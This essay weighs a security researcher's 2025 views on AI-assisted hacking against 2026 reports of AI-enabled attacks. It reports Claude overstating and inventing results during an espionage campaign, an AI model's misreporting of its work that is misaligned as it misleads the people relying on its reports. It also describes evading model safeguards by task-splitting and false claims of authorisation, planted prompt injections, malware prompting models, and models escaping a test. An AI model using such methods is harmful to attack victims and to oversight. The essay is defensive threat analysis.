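In 2025 Roccia thought that language models made attackers faster, but that building a serious exploit still took skill and that malware using these models was at an early stage. He gave these opinions briefly in one interview and two social media posts, without supporting data. Evidence from 2026 supports him on speed and mostly on skill. His view of autonomy looks dated, because several kinds of attacker now work in a way that seemed exceptional when he commented on it.

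### What he said in 2025

In the CISO Tradecraft interview, G Mark Hardy asked whether writing a successful zero-day exploit might now be "just a matter of prompt engineering". A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Roccia answered that building a reliable one still required some programming and an understanding of the technology, but that models sped up the process by helping researchers and attackers understand the technology. He thought that "we are still at the beginning" but are getting there "slowly but surely".

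He added that companies were giving attackers more to aim at by adopting AI so quickly. Later, speaking about defenders rather than attackers, he called AI a "force multiplier" that made work ten times faster. His example was his own analysis of a ransomware leak.

On 13 November 2025, Roccia summarised Google's report on malware that uses language models. He wrote that several such programs were in the wild and called this a "constant but still experimental trend". The next day he wrote about Anthropic's report on a Chinese espionage campaign, in which Claude had run "almost an entire intrusion chain at scale". He described the case as "interesting but not really new".

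Capability uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without one. People arguing about it often mix up four claims: that models speed up attackers' work, that they let novices do what only experts could do before, that they make new kinds of attack possible, and that they can carry out attacks with little human direction. Roccia clearly made the first claim. He rejected a strong version of the second, at least for zero-days, without denying that novices gain something. On the third, he accepted that malware was using models in new ways but thought the trend was experimental. On the fourth, he didn't dispute that Claude had done most of the work in the espionage campaign, but he doubted that this was new. That doubt doesn't settle how dangerous the campaign was, because an old technique can do far more damage once it takes little effort to use.

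### Faster work

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives a click-through rate of 54% for phishing that uses AI, against about 12% for more traditional campaigns. Microsoft calls this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, an increase of 350%. Microsoft doesn't describe the campaigns it compared or their targets. Attackers who use AI may also choose their victims more carefully, so the model's writing may not explain the whole difference.

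Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the work in the espionage campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to enter a system, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

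Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a similar gain in scale in May 2026. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

None of these is a controlled comparison, and Klein's figure is an estimate. But they all show an effect in the same direction, and Roccia's claim about speed was modest enough that a much smaller effect would still support it.

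### Novices and experts

The best support for Roccia's view of skill is the prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines, because Talos could collect them without an AI company having caught anyone. Talos's researchers concluded that an attacker's existing skill "largely determines" how much they get out of AI. Novices could build working malicious tools, but the tools were limited and the novices struggled to improve them.

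One novice wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to already control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. A model supplied the basic tool, but the novice understood little of the code and had to keep persuading the increasingly reluctant model to fix it. Another operator, apparently a junior security tester, had a model build and run a program that tried around 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

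A third case shows that the useful skill needn't be programming. An experienced bulk-mail operator had AI build a platform to check which addresses on a list of tens of millions were still active. The operator knew how email providers limit suspicious senders and designed parts of the system, but left nearly all the coding to the model. The platform ran, though the digital signature on its messages was broken throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began limiting its mail. Roccia had said that a zero-day required both understanding and some programming. This project was much easier, and it relied mainly on the operator's understanding of email.

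Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) also found that the critical difference was combining a sound method of using AI with expertise in the subject. Most users of criminal forums asked a model for malware as if typing into a search engine.

Anthropic's study of banned accounts seems at first to contradict this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each of 832 accounts a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in it.

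The two findings are compatible because Talos's researchers looked at what attackers managed to build and do, while Guru and colleagues measured how worrying the activity was. An account could score highly without a successful attack, so a novice who asks for help inside a victim's network may score higher than an expert who asks for help with a script, even if the novice achieves nothing.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

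Roccia's zero-day remark was about building a reliable exploit, which comes late in a longer process. Someone has to find a flaw, show that an outsider can reach it, write code that exploits it and get that code to work on real systems.

Models have greatly sped up the search for flaws. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) interviewed three security leaders who said AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Much of this searching is legitimate. In the Cisco Talos logs, an apparently genuine researcher used a model to produce more than 40 findings for a programme that pays people to report flaws. Those findings help the software's owner if it can fix the flaws in time.

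Turning a flaw into a working attack is often harder. A Chinese-speaking user in the same logs had an AI agent adapt exploit code for an alleged new flaw in NGINX, a common web server. The agent seemed to crash the server repeatedly but never gained control of it.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini.

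This exploit was also limited because it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Google may have prevented its use by finding it first, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers can use a model to find an unknown flaw, but weaker evidence that the model gave them a reliable means of attack.

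The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are harder to reconcile with Roccia's caution. A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents examine the software in network and security appliances, suggest possible flaws, write exploits, test them on copies in a lab, and repeat the process until something worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month, and the group developed working exploits for several families of appliances. It also tried to exploit the same appliances at several government organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates but not novices, since they studied computer and communication engineering and one had been an intern at a security company.

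A French-speaking hacktivist went further, using Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a widely used system for running websites, and taking control of at least four sites with it. The hacktivist had also built a custom scanner for finding exposed API keys, which suggests either some experience or a great deal of help. If it was mostly help, the case is a direct counterexample to what Roccia told Hardy.

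Models have also completed the whole process without an attacker. Cisco Talos described an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, in which models escaped from an authorised test, combined real flaws and broke into working systems. The incident shows what the models could do, but the testers had relaxed the models' safeguards, so a criminal using an ordinary account might not get the same help.

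### Malware that uses a model

Roccia called AI malware "experimental", which closely matched the report he was summarising. In that report, from November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with AI features and gave the status of each.

| Program | What it uses AI or prompts for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains prompts meant to mislead AI security tools | Seen in operations |
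| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software misses it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts for a ransomware attack as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect files and system information | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets | Seen in operations |

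Only two of the three programs seen in operations queried a language model. The third, FRUITSHELL, contained prompts meant to get past defenders' AI. PROMPTFLUX had the most ambitious design, but it couldn't yet break into a computer, and its developer had switched off the function that would let it update itself.

Little had changed by February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, a program that uses Gemini to generate code for downloading and running other malware, and thought one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. Google had not yet seen state-backed groups or influence operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

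In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, a program that runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and follows the instructions it gets back about where to tap or swipe. It is more flexible than PROMPTSTEAL, which carried fixed requests, because its operators can give it different goals. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

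Other attackers used AI for the much simpler task of disguising malware. LONGSTREAM, which Google linked to Russian activity against Ukraine, contains a lot of harmless code that a model probably wrote to hide the program's purpose, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

These programs use models in new ways, but mostly to steal information or avoid detection, as earlier malware did. Attackers' targets have changed more clearly. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who stole AI companies' keys by planting instructions in a system that one of the companies used for automated testing. The criminal then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Roccia's warning that AI adoption would give attackers more targets has held up well.

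### The espionage campaign and autonomy

The campaign that Roccia called "not really new" began in September 2025 or earlier. According to Anthropic, the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software then split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to several instances of Claude.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The operators decided when to start exploiting the flaws, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

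That percentage measures how the group divided the work, not how well the attack went. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the roughly 30 targets. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

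Roccia was right if he meant that the techniques were old. According to Anthropic, the group's own software mainly connected existing security tools and added no new capabilities. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace, quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, thought that AI had coordinated "the same techniques we've seen for years". Roccia's next sentence was about offensive AI with autonomous agents, so he may have been thinking of agents that security testers were already using.

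But using such agents in a real espionage campaign seems to have been new. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo on the case, describes it as apparently the first publicly known example of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. Anthropic had described AI-assisted intrusions earlier in 2025, but people directed those much more closely.

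Guru and colleagues found that the group behind the campaign used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because Claude linked the techniques together and carried them out. An analyst who looked only at the list of techniques would have found little new, which may help explain Roccia's reaction.

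Most accounts in the study were doing something less advanced. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In March 2026, the month the study ended, Microsoft wrote that a human was typically still involved in attacks that used AI.

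By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the espionage group's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". In one case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Google's wording has also changed, and its Threat Intelligence Group titled its November 2026 update "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

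In the operations Anthropic described, people still choose the targets and review the stolen data. Even so, these operations are hard to call experimental. One attacker can now run several intrusions at once, often without understanding each victim's systems in detail.

### Whether his 2025 view still holds

The case that Roccia was too cautious is strongest for people with moderate skills. The hacktivist and the students did work that would once have suggested a larger or more experienced team. They also did it without the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anyone can now download software that copies much of the espionage group's set-up. Cisco Talos also found that simply claiming to have permission was often enough to get past a model's safeguards.

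In Roccia's defence, he said that a reliable zero-day still required some knowledge, not that models gave attackers little help. The most capable attackers of 2026, who included Russian spies, established criminals and engineering students, generally had that knowledge. The novices in the Talos logs got stuck on problems that a better programmer could have solved, and the criminals who had a zero-day may have spoiled it themselves. His remark about needing to understand the technology holds up better than his remark about programming, which a model can now often do for the attacker.

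The published cases can overstate typical misuse and understate what the best attackers can do. AI companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose some cases because they are unusual. Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The Talos logs don't depend on what AI companies detect or report, but they come from attackers who left records behind. A careful expert running a downloaded model would probably appear in none of these collections.
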